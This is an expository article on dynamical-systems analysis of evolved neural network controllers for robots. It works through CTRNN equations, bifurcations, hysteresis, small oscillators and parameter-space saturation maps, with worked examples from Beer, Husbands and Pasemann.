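# Dynamical-systems analysis of evolved neural controllers

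## What the controllers are and what counts as understanding one

Evolutionary robotics is a branch of robotics and artificial-life research in which experimenters breed the control systems of real or simulated robots instead of programming them. The control system is usually a small neural network that takes in sensor readings and drives motors. A search procedure modelled on natural selection sets the network's parameters. The resulting robot may walk, avoid walls or catch falling objects. The experimenter knows every parameter of the network but not how those parameters produce the behaviour. Dynamical-systems analysis is one way to find out. It treats the network, often together with the robot's body and surroundings, as a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations, and uses the mathematics of such systems to explain why the robot moves as it does.

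### The network equation

Much of this work uses the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that the connections may form loops, so that a neuron can influence itself, directly or by way of others. In a network of N neurons, each neuron i obeys the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

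Here y_i is the state of neuron i, roughly comparable to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and dy_i/dt is the rate at which that state changes. The output of neuron j is σ(y_j + θ_j), where θ_j is the neuron's bias and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The sum adds the weighted outputs of all the neurons, including i itself. I_i is input from outside the network, such as from a light sensor. The time constant τ_i sets how slowly the neuron's state changes.

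The term −y_i acts as a leak. A neuron with no incoming connections and a constant input drifts towards a state equal to that input, with about 37% of the gap left after one time constant and 5% after three. When neurons are connected, the value each one drifts towards depends on the outputs of others that are drifting too. The bias sets where on the S-curve a neuron operates. With a bias of −5 and a state of 0, the output is below 0.01 and the neuron is saturated, meaning that a modest input hardly changes its output.

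A fully connected network of N neurons has N² weights, N biases and N time constants, so a ten-neuron network has 120 parameters. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) uses a ten-neuron controller with weights and biases between −5 and 5 and time constants between 0 and 3.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) chose this model because it is arguably the simplest nonlinear neural network that runs in continuous time, is fairly tractable, captures some key features of nerve cells, and can approximate any smooth dynamical system. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), the approximation result covers only finite stretches of time and requires a sufficiently large network. The choice of equation therefore rules out very little in principle, but the theorem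 doesn't show what five neurons can do. The survey also treats the combination of leak, recurrent nonlinearity and input as the canonical form for continuous-time neural computation, so the equation is not specific to evolutionary robotics.

Because a CTRNN's states outlast the inputs that changed them, the network can respond differently to the same sensor reading at different times. Beer adds that different readings can also leave the network in the same state. Even a complete table of inputs and outputs therefore cannot explain such a controller.

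### How evolution sets the parameters

Inman Harvey describes the usual procedure in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*. The experimenter decides how a string of symbols or numbers, the genotype, translates into a network. The computer then generates a population of random genotypes, builds the network each one specifies, tests that network by having it control a robot, and gives the whole trial a single score, its fitness. The better scorers become parents. Their offspring inherit the parental strings, often mixed from two parents, with a few random changes called mutations. The offspring go through the same trial, and the cycle repeats for many generations. One such search, from one random starting population, is called an evolutionary run.

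In an early example from the University of Sussex, *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (1993), Husbands, Harvey and Cliff evolved controllers for a simulated cylindrical robot in a round arena. The robot had two driven wheels and, in the basic experiment, only bumpers and whiskers for sensors. Each trial began at a random position close to the wall. The score was the sum of exp(−s·r²) over the whole run, where r is the robot's distance from the centre and s is a constant, so time near the wall earned almost nothing. The score rewarded being near the centre but did not specify how to get there. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations.

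Writing a good score takes care. Harvey gives the example of a robot that should cross a crowded floor without collisions. An experimenter who rewards distance travelled tends to get robots that spin in tight circles, and has to change the formula so that straight movement scores higher. Most researchers run these trials in simulation because trials on hardware are slow, batteries run down, and a bad controller can damage the robot or hurt a bystander (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2003, *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*). However, a controller may exploit features of the simulation that the real world lacks. Moderate simulated noise helps prevent this, but excessive noise can produce controllers that depend on it. Simulation also lets the analyst measure every variable and replay any moment exactly.

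The procedure leaves the mechanism unknown because the score depends only on what the robot does. Two networks that work in entirely different ways receive equal scores if they move the robot equally well. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, counted this as a strength, because the experimenter can evolve a behaviour without a theory of how to achieve it. When they gave the arena robot two crude light sensors and let evolution set the sensors' angles along with the network, they obtained robots that steered by sight, although the scoring formula had no term for vision. An observer could not have worked out from the formula alone which sensors the robots were using.

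This ignorance is odd, because the experimenter can print every weight in the network and rerun every trial. Harvey still calls the typical result "complex and opaque", and thinks it may in some cases be impossible to analyse. The arena robot's network was complex and opaque, but not impossible to analyse.

### State space, attractors and bifurcations in a pendulum clock

A pendulum clock can illustrate nearly all the terms the analysis needs. Two numbers, the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity, describe its condition at any instant. (A full description of the clock would add the cogs and the falling weight.) Plotting each number on its own axis gives the pendulum's state space, a plane in which every point is a possible condition. As the pendulum moves, it traces a path, or trajectory, through this plane.

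Without the driving weight, friction shrinks the pendulum's swing, and its trajectory spirals inwards until the pendulum hangs still. This is an equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes, and it is stable because the effect of a small nudge dies away. A pendulum on a rigid rod also has an unstable equilibrium upside down, where the slightest disturbance topples it.

When the weight is back on and the pendulum gets a firm push, the escapement, the toothed mechanism between weight and pendulum, delivers a small kick at each swing that makes up for friction. A swing that starts too wide shrinks and one that starts somewhat too narrow grows, until both reach the same amplitude. In state space, both trajectories approach the same closed loop, called a stable limit cycle. A limit cycle must be isolated from other closed paths. A pendulum without friction would also repeat its motion forever,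 but at whatever amplitude it started with, so its loops lie arbitrarily close together and none of them is a limit cycle.

Stable equilibria and stable limit cycles are both attractors, meaning that nearby states converge on them. The driven clock has one of each. A pendulum pushed too weakly to release the escapement comes to rest, so the attractor the clock reaches depends on its starting state. The transient is the period before the clock settles, while the swing is still growing or shrinking.

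As a pendulum clock's driving weight gets lighter, the pendulum's regular swing narrows but persists. At a critical weight the pendulum no longer reaches the escapement, the limit cycle vanishes, and rest is the only attractor left. A bifurcation is a change like this in the number, kind or stability of attractors as some quantity passes a critical value.

A continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) with N neurons has an N-dimensional state space, and its sensory input acts as a parameter. As the input changes, the attractors move, and at certain values they appear or disappear. A robot's input may change long before its network settles on an attractor. In Beer's best-known case, an agent catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, and its entire behaviour takes place during a transient, before the network has settled.

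### Where the work came from, and "frictionless brains"

Two groups began this line of research at about the same time. Beer and J. C. Gallagher published "Evolving dynamical neural networks for adaptive behavior" in 1992, and the first Sussex papers by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands appeared within about a year of it. The Sussex group used its own neuron model instead of the CTRNN. This model included time delays, added noise and a separate "veto" channel through which one neuron can silence another.

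Cliff and colleagues argued for evolving controllers mainly on engineering grounds. A hand-built robot controller consists of modules, and the designer has to foresee how they will interact, both inside the robot and through its environment. The number of possible interactions can grow much faster than the number of modules, so they expected hand design to become prohibitively difficult as the desired behaviour grew more sophisticated. They also wanted evolution to work on neurons and connections rather than instructions in a high-level programming language, because such a language builds in its designer's idea of how to divide up the problem. Experience had not yet supported their case by 2003, when Sofge and colleagues conceded that evolved controllers were often very simple and that a carefully hand-coded program could easily outperform them.

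Beer's reasons were scientific, and they have aged better. An animal's behaviour depends on its nervous system, body and surroundings together, and he thought the experimental methods of the time could not measure all of these at once in any animal. Even with the data, he thought, researchers would lack the concepts to make sense of them. Galileo had made progress on motion by considering planes without friction, and Beer likewise proposed to study "frictionless brains" with equally idealised bodies and environments. Because he was interested in cognition, he chose tasks that call for what he called minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, by Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern, traces the popularity of the phrase "minimal cognition" to this work. Beer wanted worked examples against which to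 check general claims about what cognition requires. He was not, they note, trying to draw the line where cognition begins. Harvey puts the same purpose more bluntly, saying that if an agent made of known parts does X, nobody can maintain that X requires some further ingredient.

Beer concedes three drawbacks of studying idealised agents. They are unlikely ever to yield the specific numerical predictions that a realistic model of an animal can. The experimenter makes many subjective choices, including the task, body and search algorithm, and each introduces its own bias. Many details of any analysis will reflect those choices, so their relevance to real nervous systems is doubtful. He replies that the aim is conceptual clarity, that every set of choices is a hypothesis to explore, and that general principles can only come from working through concrete cases in full.

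The replies are reasonable, but the last is a promise not yet kept, and the comparison with Galileo is incomplete. A physicist who understands the frictionless plane knows how to add friction back as one more force, but nobody has an equally clear method for adding to a fourteen-neuron agent the features of an animal that it lacks. Comparing many agents can substitute for such a method by showing which findings hold when the details change. Beer and his colleagues had done this for evolved walkers, but in 2003 he noted that it remained to be done for the circle-and-diamond task.

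### Five tests of understanding

Husbands and colleagues published one of the first full explanations of an evolved controller, and it makes a good test case. The fittest of their arena robots with only touch sensors followed a wide, wandering path by alternating between straight runs and curves. To explain this behavior, they set aside the units that played no part in it and traced the signals through the rest.

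The drive comes from what they call a generator unit, a neuron that excites itself through at least three feedback loops, either directly or via other neurons. Each pass through a neuron halves a signal, so three loops multiply it by 1.5. Small random fluctuations inside the neuron therefore grow until its output reaches the ceiling of 1. The output can stay there despite the worst possible noise, which subtracts 0.1, only if the multiplier exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Two loops give a multiplier of exactly 1, so at least three are needed. They calculate that the unit reaches its ceiling within 40 network cycles with a probability above 0.999.

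In the wandering robot, the left wheel runs steadily at half speed. The neuron that drives the right wheel receives 1.0 from the generator unit and about 0.35 from two other neurons, which gives it an output of about 0.67. This is the motor's threshold between half speed and full speed. Noise moves the output between 0.55 and 0.79, so the right wheel keeps changing speed and the robot alternates between straight and curved motion. The controller thus uses noise that an engineer would normally try to suppress in a motor circuit.

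Claims that an evolved controller is "understood" vary widely in strength. To judge how well an account of a controller explains the robot, it helps to ask five separate questions about it.

1. Does it describe the behaviour? A good description covers failures and unusual conditions as well as the trials that earned the score. It does not require opening up the network at all.
2. Does it predict new behaviour? The account should say in advance what the agent will do in a situation that nobody has yet tried.
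3. Does it predict the effect of interventions? The usual ones are lesions, which remove a neuron or connection, and clamping, which holds a neuron or sensor at a chosen value while everything else runs. Almost any network misbehaves if one damages it enough, so the account has to predict how the behaviour will change.
4. Does it trace the behaviour to particular neurons and connections, so that one can follow the chain from sensor to motor?
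5. Does it hold for other solutions of the same task, from other evolutionary runs, or does it fit one network only?

The arena account does very well on tracing and well on description. It also implies two predictions. In a larger arena, the robot should wander in the same way until it touches something, because no sensor contributes to its path. Switching off the noise mid-run should stop the right wheel from changing speed. Husbands and colleagues report neither experiment. They partly address other solutions. Nearly all the successful networks they studied contained at least one generator unit, but the finely balanced motor neuron belongs to a single controller.

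An account of a controller can be general at one level of description but not at another. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task have widely different weights but the same arrangement of equilibria. These networks had no bodies and were trained, not evolved, on tasks such as storing bits, so applying the finding to evolved robots would require further evidence. It does suggest that comparing attractors may reveal a common solution even when comparing weights does not.

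### The order of work

An analysis usually begins with the agent's behaviour, to establish what needs explaining. The experimenter varies starting positions, objects and timing, much as a psychologist would with an animal, and records when the agent fails.

The next method is frozen-input analysis, in which the experimenter holds the sensory input constant, finds the network's equilibria and limit cycles, and repeats this for other input values. This shows where the network is heading at each moment, but not its current state. Beer notes that the method is rigorous when the network settles much faster than its input changes. If the two speeds are similar, as they were in his agent, the network lags behind its moving attractors, and the lag becomes part of the explanation.

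After studying the network in isolation, the analyst has to restore the coupling, letting the network's output move the body and the body's movement change the input. Leaving this out can give a wrong answer. The agents in *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) had one neuron each. A single CTRNN neuron with constant input can only settle to an equilibrium, and the isolated network did so. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby states separate, was −0.414, and a negative value means that they converge. When two such agents interacted, their neurons fell into a fairly regular oscillation. Analyzing either neuron alone would not have revealed this oscillation, because it is a property of the coupled system formed by the two agents and their environment.

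After describing the coupled behaviour, the analyst traces it to neurons and connections and intervenes to check the result. The order can vary. Beer analysed the whole coupled system first, then separated agent from environment, and turned to the neurons last. Analysts generally need to explain at least one agent in detail before comparing evolutionary runs, because until then they do not know which features to compare.

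## Finding the equilibria and cycles of one- and two-neuron networks

Finding every equilibrium and limit cycle of a one- or two-neuron network at a fixed input requires little more than hand calculation. Beer described these cases in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995). Even networks this small can act as a memory or a switch, or produce a rhythm.

### One neuron with a self-connection

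Take a single neuron that feeds its output o back to itself with weight w. Bias and input affect it only through their sum, J = θ + I, so it helps to measure the state from the bias and write x = y + θ. The neuron's equation becomes

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + w\,o + J, \qquad o = \sigma(x)$$

At an equilibrium the right-hand side is zero, so x = w·o + J. Solving this for x is awkward, because x also sits inside σ. Solving for J is easy. Since x = ln(o/(1−o)), each output o is an equilibrium at exactly one value of J:

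$$J = \ln\frac{o}{1-o} - w\,o$$

To find out whether the equilibrium is stable, suppose that a disturbance raises x by a small amount δ. The leak pulls the state back at a rate proportional to δ. The disturbance also raises the output by o(1−o)·δ, because o(1−o) is the slope of the S-curve at that point, and the self-connection feeds back w times as much. The disturbance dies away if w·o(1−o) is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. At the boundary,

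$$w\,o(1-o) = 1$$

a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and disappear. This is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

The product o(1−o) has a maximum of 1/4, at o = 0.5. When w is below 4, the feedback is therefore always weaker than the leak, and the neuron has one stable equilibrium for every J. When w is above 4, two outputs satisfy the fold condition. Between the corresponding values of J, the neuron is bistable, with two stable equilibria separated by an unstable one.

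For w = 8 the condition reads o(1−o) = 1/8, which gives o ≈ 0.146 and o ≈ 0.854. Putting these into the formula for J gives −2.93 and −5.07, so the neuron is bistable when bias plus input lies between those two values. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the two edges in closed form for any w of at least 4:

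$$J = \ln\frac{w-2\pm\sqrt{w(w-4)}}{2} - \frac{w\pm\sqrt{w(w-4)}}{2}$$

The bistable band is centred on −w/2 and widens quickly as w grows. Its edges meet at J = −2 when w = 4, and it is 0.31 wide at w = 5, 2.13 at w = 8 and 8.59 at w = 16. The time constant affects only how fast the neuron's state changes, not where it settles, so the formula covers every one-neuron network.

A single neuron with constant input always settles to an equilibrium. It cannot oscillate because its state moves along a line, so it would have to pass through some point in both directions, and the equation gives only one direction of motion at each point.

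### Memory and hysteresis

Suppose that J rises slowly from −6 to −2 and then falls slowly back. The neuron with w = 8 settles at these outputs along the way:

| Bias plus input, J | Output while J rises | Output while J falls |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.901 |
| −4 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| −3 | 0.099 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

As J increases, the output stays low until J reaches −2.93, where the low equilibrium vanishes and the output jumps from about 0.15 to 0.99. As J decreases, the output stays high until J reaches −5.07. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. A thermostat that switches on at one temperature and off at a higher one behaves similarly.

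With a bias of −4 and no input, the same neuron is a one-bit memory. An input of +2 leaves only the high state, and if it lasts long enough, the output stays at 0.98 after the input ends. An input of −2 resets the neuron. The weights do not change, so the neuron's only record of the input is which attractor it occupies.

This mechanism has evolved in controllers for a real robot. In *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control* (2003), Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi evolved controllers for the Khepera, a miniature two-wheeled robot. The score rewarded fast, straight driving, and each trial ended at the first collision. The network had two motor neurons and only two inputs, the averaged readings of the three left and the three right proximity sensors. All the very successful networks had the same arrangement of connections, in which each motor neuron excited itself and the two inhibited each other.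 In the network they printed, the self-excitation weights were 1.46 and 3.19.

Those self-weights are below 4, but the Khepera network has a lower threshold for bistability. It updates in discrete steps and uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-curve from −1 to 1 whose steepest slope is 1 instead of 1/4. The same argument therefore gives bistability for self-weights above 1.

Pasemann and colleagues used lesions to find which connections mattered, and attributed the robot's behaviour to three overlapping hystereses. Each self-connection produces one that governs how far the robot turns at an obstacle, and the mutual inhibition produces a broader one that gets it out of sharp corners and dead ends. A robot without memory can get stuck in a corner, turning away from the left wall until it senses the right one and then turning back. Hysteresis prevents this by keeping the robot turning in the same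 direction.

The fold condition shows how much the mutual inhibition contributes. The researchers also built a symmetrical version of the controller by hand, with self-weights of 2 and mutual inhibition of −3.5. Alone, each of its motor neurons would be bistable for net inputs between −0.53 and 0.53. When the two inhibit each other, one runs its wheel forwards and the other backwards, and equal and opposite inputs reverse the turn only when they exceed about 3.48, more than six times the limit for a single neuron. The paper doesn't count successful escapes, but it reports that physical robots behaved much like the simulated ones.

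### Nullclines and the Jacobian

The state space of a two-neuron network is a plane, so one can draw the whole system on paper. The usual first step is to plot two curves called nullclines. Neuron 1's nullcline is the set of points where neuron 1's state is momentarily constant, whether or not neuron 2's state is changing. Neuron 2's nullcline is defined the same way, and the equilibria are the points where the two curves cross.

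In terms of the outputs, neuron 1's nullcline has an explicit formula. With w₂₁ the weight from neuron 2 onto neuron 1 and J₁ the bias plus input of neuron 1, it is

$$o_2 = \frac{1}{w_{21}}\left[\ln\frac{o_1}{1-o_1} - w_{11}o_1 - J_1\right]$$

The bracketed expression is the same as in the one-neuron calculation, with neuron 2's contribution acting as extra input. If neuron 1's self-weight is above 4, its nullcline folds, and neuron 1 has three equilibria for each fixed value of o₂ within some range. If both neurons' nullclines fold, they can cross at up to nine points.

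The crossings show where the equilibria are, but not whether they are stable. For that one needs the Jacobian, a table showing how fast each neuron's rate of change responds to a small change in each neuron's state. With both time constants equal to 1, it is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 + w_{11}o_1(1-o_1) & w_{21}o_2(1-o_2) \\ w_{12}o_1(1-o_1) & -1 + w_{22}o_2(1-o_2) \end{pmatrix}$$

As before, the diagonal entries measure each neuron's self-excitation against its leak, and the other two measure how strongly each neuron affects the other.

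The eigenvalues of this matrix are the growth rates of small disturbances. If both have negative real parts, the equilibrium is stable. If one is positive and the other negative, it is a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. If they are a complex pair a ± bi, disturbances spiral, growing or shrinking at rate a and turning at rate b.

A two-neuron equilibrium can lose stability in two ordinary ways. When an eigenvalue passes through zero, the network undergoes a fold, as a single neuron can. When the real part of a complex pair changes from negative to positive, the network undergoes a Hopf bifurcation, which is impossible in a single neuron. Nearby trajectories begin to spiral away from the equilibrium, and a limit cycle appears or disappears around it. Beer shows that with time constants of 1, the Hopf bifurcation occurs where w₁₁o₁(1−o₁) + w₂₂o₂(1−o₂) = 2,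 provided that the eigenvalues are complex. The cross-weights do not appear in this sum, but they help determine whether the eigenvalues are complex.

### A two-neuron oscillator

In a two-neuron example, each neuron has a self-weight of 4.5 and a time constant of 1. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight +1, and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 with weight −1. The biases are −2.75 for neuron 1 and −1.75 for neuron 2.

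For w = 4.5, each neuron alone has a bistable band only 0.11 wide, from about −2.31 to −2.19. Neuron 1's bias plus its input from neuron 2 ranges from −2.75, when neuron 2 is off, to −1.75, when neuron 2 is fully on. This range is centred on the band and much wider than it, so neuron 2 can switch neuron 1 on and off. The corresponding sum for neuron 2 has the same range, but neuron 1 lowers the sum instead of raising it.

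The two neurons switch on and off in a repeating cycle. When both are on, inhibition from neuron 1 switches neuron 2 off. Neuron 1 then loses the excitation it received from neuron 2 and switches off too. With the inhibition gone, neuron 2 comes back on, and its output switches neuron 1 on again.

To prove that the rhythm exists, look for equilibria. If both outputs are 0.5, neuron 1 receives 2.25 from itself and 0.5 from neuron 2, which its bias of −2.75 cancels exactly. Neuron 2 receives 2.25 from itself and −0.5 from neuron 1, which its bias of −1.75 also cancels. Both values of x are therefore 0, which corresponds to outputs of 0.5, so this is an equilibrium. The nullclines cross nowhere else. At outputs of 0.5 the slope of each S-curve is 1/4, and the Jacobian is

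$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.125 & 0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 0.125 ± 0.25i. Their real part is positive, so the equilibrium is unstable. A small disturbance spirals outwards, taking about 25 time constants per turn and growing about 23-fold each turn.

The spiral cannot grow forever because the neurons' outputs lie between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 receives a total between 0 and 5.5 from the network, and the leak brings its state into that range. Neuron 2's state likewise ends up between −1 and 4.5. Every trajectory therefore enters the rectangle formed by these two ranges and stays there, and the only equilibrium inside repels nearby trajectories.

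Two trajectories in a plane cannot cross, because each point of the state space has only one direction of motion. A path that winds round inside the rectangle therefore has to stay on one side of its own earlier track. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which builds on this fact, a planar trajectory that stays in a bounded region and does not come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium approaches a closed path. For this network, that path is a limit cycle surrounding the point with both outputs at 0.5.

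The network oscillates only if its self-weights are neither too small nor too large. If both equal w, and the biases are adjusted to keep the equilibrium at 0.5, the real part of the eigenvalues is w/4 − 1. Below w = 4 the equilibrium is stable and disturbances die away. At w = 4 the network undergoes a Hopf bifurcation, and a small cycle grows out of the equilibrium. With self-weights of 7, each neuron's bistable band is so wide that the cross-connections can no longer switch the neuron on or off. The network then stops oscillating and has four stable equilibria, one for each combination of on and off.

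The theorem guarantees at least one cycle but does not determine how many there are. Beer worked through an example in which neuron 1 has a self-weight of 10, neuron 2 has a self-weight of 2, and the cross-weights are 10 and −10. For some biases, this network has a stable and an unstable limit cycle, one inside the other, which merge and vanish as the biases change. Such a network can have both a stable equilibrium and a stable rhythm, like the pendulum clock, so an analyst who computed only the eigenvalues at the equilibrium would miss the rhythm. The range of biases where this happens seems to be small, since the curves that bound it are visible on Beer's map only at high magnification.

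### Slow and fast inputs

We can use frozen-input analysis to study the oscillator when neuron 1 receives a varying input I. Between I = −0.25 and I = 0.25, the network's single equilibrium remains unstable, so the network must oscillate. At either end of this range, the equilibrium regains its stability in a Hopf bifurcation. By I = 1, neuron 1 receives enough drive to stay on whatever neuron 2 does, and the network settles at outputs of about 0.92 and 0.10.

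If the input rises slowly, over thousands of time constants, the network's behaviour follows this list of attractors closely. It oscillates until soon after the input passes the critical region, and its outputs then track the stable equilibrium as it moves.

A fast input breaks this correspondence, as the one-neuron memory shows. Suppose the neuron with w = 8 and a bias of −4 is resting in its low state when it receives an input of +2. Frozen-input analysis gives a single attractor at that input, with output close to 1, but the state takes time to reach it. If the input ends after two time constants, the output has risen only to about 0.19. This is below 0.5, where the unstable equilibrium lies once the input is gone, so the neuron falls back to its low state. The input has to last about 3.1 time constants to set the memory, so a prediction based on the attractors alone would be wrong for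 every shorter pulse.

The delay also depends on how close the input is to a bifurcation. Near a stable equilibrium the neuron responds as if its time constant were

$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\tau}{1 - w\,o(1-o)}$$

In the low state, the relaxation time is 1.2τ at J = −4 and 3.5τ at J = −3, and it becomes infinite at the fold. When the input changes at a slow, steady rate, the state trails its moving equilibrium by about this time, so the lag grows as the equilibrium nears the point where it disappears.

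The neuron is still slow just past the fold. When the input brings J to −2.9, slightly beyond the critical −2.93, the low equilibrium no longer exists, but the neuron takes roughly 25 time constants to reach the high equilibrium. The state moves slowly near where the low equilibrium used to be because the leak and the self-excitation still nearly cancel there. A robot controlled by such a neuron might meet several obstacles in that time, and its motor output would then reflect the transient rather than the attractor.

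Whether an input is slow therefore depends on the network as well as the environment. A change over ten time constants is slow for a neuron far from a fold but fast for one close to it.

### Three or more neurons

Much of the method also works for larger networks. The analyst can still search for states in which every neuron is constant, compute the Jacobian there and find its eigenvalues. Bounded outputs still confine the trajectories. But the analyst can no longer infer a limit cycle from a bounded region with no stable equilibrium.

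That step depended on trajectories in a plane blocking one another. In three dimensions, one path can pass over another without touching it, so a bounded trajectory can go on indefinitely without settling at an equilibrium or repeating itself. One possibility is motion on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, that combines two oscillations whose periods have no common multiple. Another is chaos, in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially, so a tiny difference in the starting state soon makes prediction impossible.

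Beer suggests looking for chaos in three-neuron networks near parameter values where a fold and a Hopf bifurcation of an equilibrium coincide, giving one zero eigenvalue and a purely imaginary pair. Chaos and tori can occur near such points, although mathematicians do not yet fully understand the behaviour there. The condition requires three eigenvalues, so a two-neuron network cannot meet it. In a four-neuron network, two Hopf bifurcations can also coincide, which gives another place to look for chaos.

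The planar argument depends on the number of variables, not the number of neurons. *Bifurcation analysis of a two-neuron central pattern generator model* (2024) concerns a circuit of the kind that animals use for rhythmic movement. Each of its neurons has a second variable, so the state space has more than two dimensions, and the analysis distinguishes four types of oscillation. The argument also requires continuous time. A network that updates in discrete steps can cross its own path, so even one or two neurons can be chaotic.

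Pasemann and colleagues kept their hand-built obstacle avoider for the Khepera robot fixed and let evolution add neurons and connections until the robot would find a lamp and stay near it. After about 300 generations, one solution had a single extra neuron, which inhibited itself and formed a loop with one of the motor neurons. A pair connected this way can oscillate or behave chaotically, and recordings from the extra neuron indicated that the controller was working in the range where this happens. The fixed part could drive the robot only at nearly full speed, so the robot stayed at the lamp by rocking backwards and forwards.

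Exact formulas also quickly become impractical as networks grow. With all time constants set to 1, a two-neuron network has six parameters, a three-neuron network twelve and a four-neuron network twenty. For two neurons, Beer could write the fold and Hopf conditions as short expressions, but he had to solve some of the rarer bifurcations numerically. For three neurons, many of the expressions filled several lines or had to be replaced by numerical solutions, and for four he illustrated only the coincidence of two Hopf bifurcations. The number of equilibria can also grow quickly, since N unconnected neurons with strong self-weights have 3^N of them. Analysts of larger evolved controllers therefore usually run the network from many starting states at each fixed input and record where it settles, though this may miss an attractor that few starting states lead to.

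## Mapping which parameters give which behaviour

A full analysis of one network doesn't show how typical that network is. To find out, one can treat every network of N neurons as a point in a parameter space, with one axis for each weight, bias and time constant. For five neurons the space has 35 axes, and trying only ten values on each would mean building 10³⁵ networks, which is infeasible. Beer's *Parameter Space Structure of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006) instead uses the network equation to derive much of the map from parameters to behaviour. Beer argues that theoretical neuroscience needs such general results to get beyond isolated special cases.

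### Computing the surfaces where behaviour changes

Beer fixes the weights and maps how the network's behaviour changes as the N net inputs vary (as before, a neuron's net input J is its bias plus its external input). This slice of parameter space suits robots because a changing sensor reading alters the net inputs but not the weights.

The calculation runs backwards, from equilibria to parameters, as it did for one neuron. Any set of outputs is an equilibrium for exactly one set of net inputs:

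$$J_i = \ln\frac{o_i}{1-o_i} - \sum_j w_{ji}\,o_j$$

The Jacobian at that equilibrium depends on the outputs only through the slopes of the S-curves, s_i = o_i(1−o_i). A fold requires a zero eigenvalue, which means that the Jacobian's determinant is zero. For two neurons this gives

$$(1-w_{11}s_1)(1-w_{22}s_2) = w_{12}w_{21}s_1s_2$$

One picks a slope s₁ between 0 and 1/4, solves for s₂, and discards the solution if s₂ falls outside the same range. Every slope below 1/4 occurs at two outputs, one on each side of 0.5, so each solution usually gives four pairs of outputs. The first equation converts each pair into a point in the plane of net inputs. Repeating this for other values of s₁ traces out the fold curves. With three neurons the result is a set of surfaces, and with N neurons each solution gives up to 2^N points.

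A Hopf bifurcation requires two eigenvalues that add up to zero. A real pair such as +2 and −2 also adds up to zero but does not produce a rhythm, so one has to exclude such pairs. The time constants affect where Hopf bifurcations occur but not where folds do. Beer and Daniels (2010) report in *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks* that Beer obtained exact expressions for both kinds of bifurcation surface in networks of any size N.

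### The outermost folds

Beer plotted these surfaces for small networks and found that the outermost folds divide the space in a simple way. For example, suppose two neurons each have a self-weight of 8 and excite each other with weight 2. Alone, each neuron is bistable for net inputs between −5.07 and −2.93. When neuron 2 is on, it adds about 2 to neuron 1's input, so neuron 1's bistable band shifts to between −7.07 and −4.93. Neuron 1 therefore always settles off if its net input, not counting neuron 2's contribution, is below −7.07, and always settles on if it is above −2.93. Between those values, its final state can depend on neuron 2 or on its own history, and Beer and Daniels call it active.

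The plane of net inputs then has a central square where both neurons are active. In the arm extending from each side of the square, one neuron is active and the other is saturated, and in the four corners both are saturated. With three neurons the centre is a cube, with 6 regions where two neurons are active, 12 where one is active and 8 where none is. Since each neuron can be saturated off, active or saturated on, N neurons give 3^N regions, or 243 for five neurons. The boundaries are approximate because a saturated neuron's output is never exactly 0 or 1, but the error shrinks as neurons saturate further.

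A permanently saturated neuron contributes a constant to the others, so one can delete it and adjust their biases to compensate. A five-neuron network with three saturated neurons has the long-run dynamics of a two-neuron network, so the hand calculations for two neurons apply to it. The map doesn't show what the active neurons do. Two active neurons may oscillate, store a bit or settle to rest, and Beer and Daniels left the probabilities of these patterns to later work.

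### How often neurons saturate

Suppose an experimenter draws every weight and bias at random from fixed ranges. If all the other neurons are active, a neuron is also active when its bias falls between the two outermost boundaries set by its incoming weights. The probability of this is the average distance between those boundaries, counting only the part within the permitted bias range, divided by the width of that range. Daniels (2006) notes in *Estimating Saturation Volumes in CTRNNs* that time constants do not enter this calculation because they do not affect saturation.

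The probability that all N neurons are active is the single-neuron probability raised to the power N. The other regions take more work because a network can seem to belong to two of them. If both neurons in the example have a net input of −6, they seem saturated because each stays off while the other is off. But both are active, because their mutual excitation keeps them on if they both start on. Beer and Daniels subtract such overlaps. Beer's original method needed more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals to find the probability that a four-neuron network has no active neuron, while the revised method needs 30 one-dimensional ones.

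With weights and biases drawn evenly from −10 to 10, the formulas give these probabilities, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Neurons in network | None active | One active | Two active | Three active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 26% | – | – |
| 2 | 52% | 26% | 22% | – |
| 3 | 36% | 19% | 21% | 25% |

More than a third of random three-neuron networks are inert in the long run. The probability that every neuron is active dips at two neurons and then recovers, because adding neurons has two opposing effects. Each added neuron widens the range of input that the others can receive, so the chance that a neuron's bias falls between the boundaries of the all-active region rises from 26% with one neuron to 47% with two and 63% with three. But more biases also have to fall there at once. As networks grow, the first effect eventually outweighs the second, and the probability that all neurons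 are active approaches 1.

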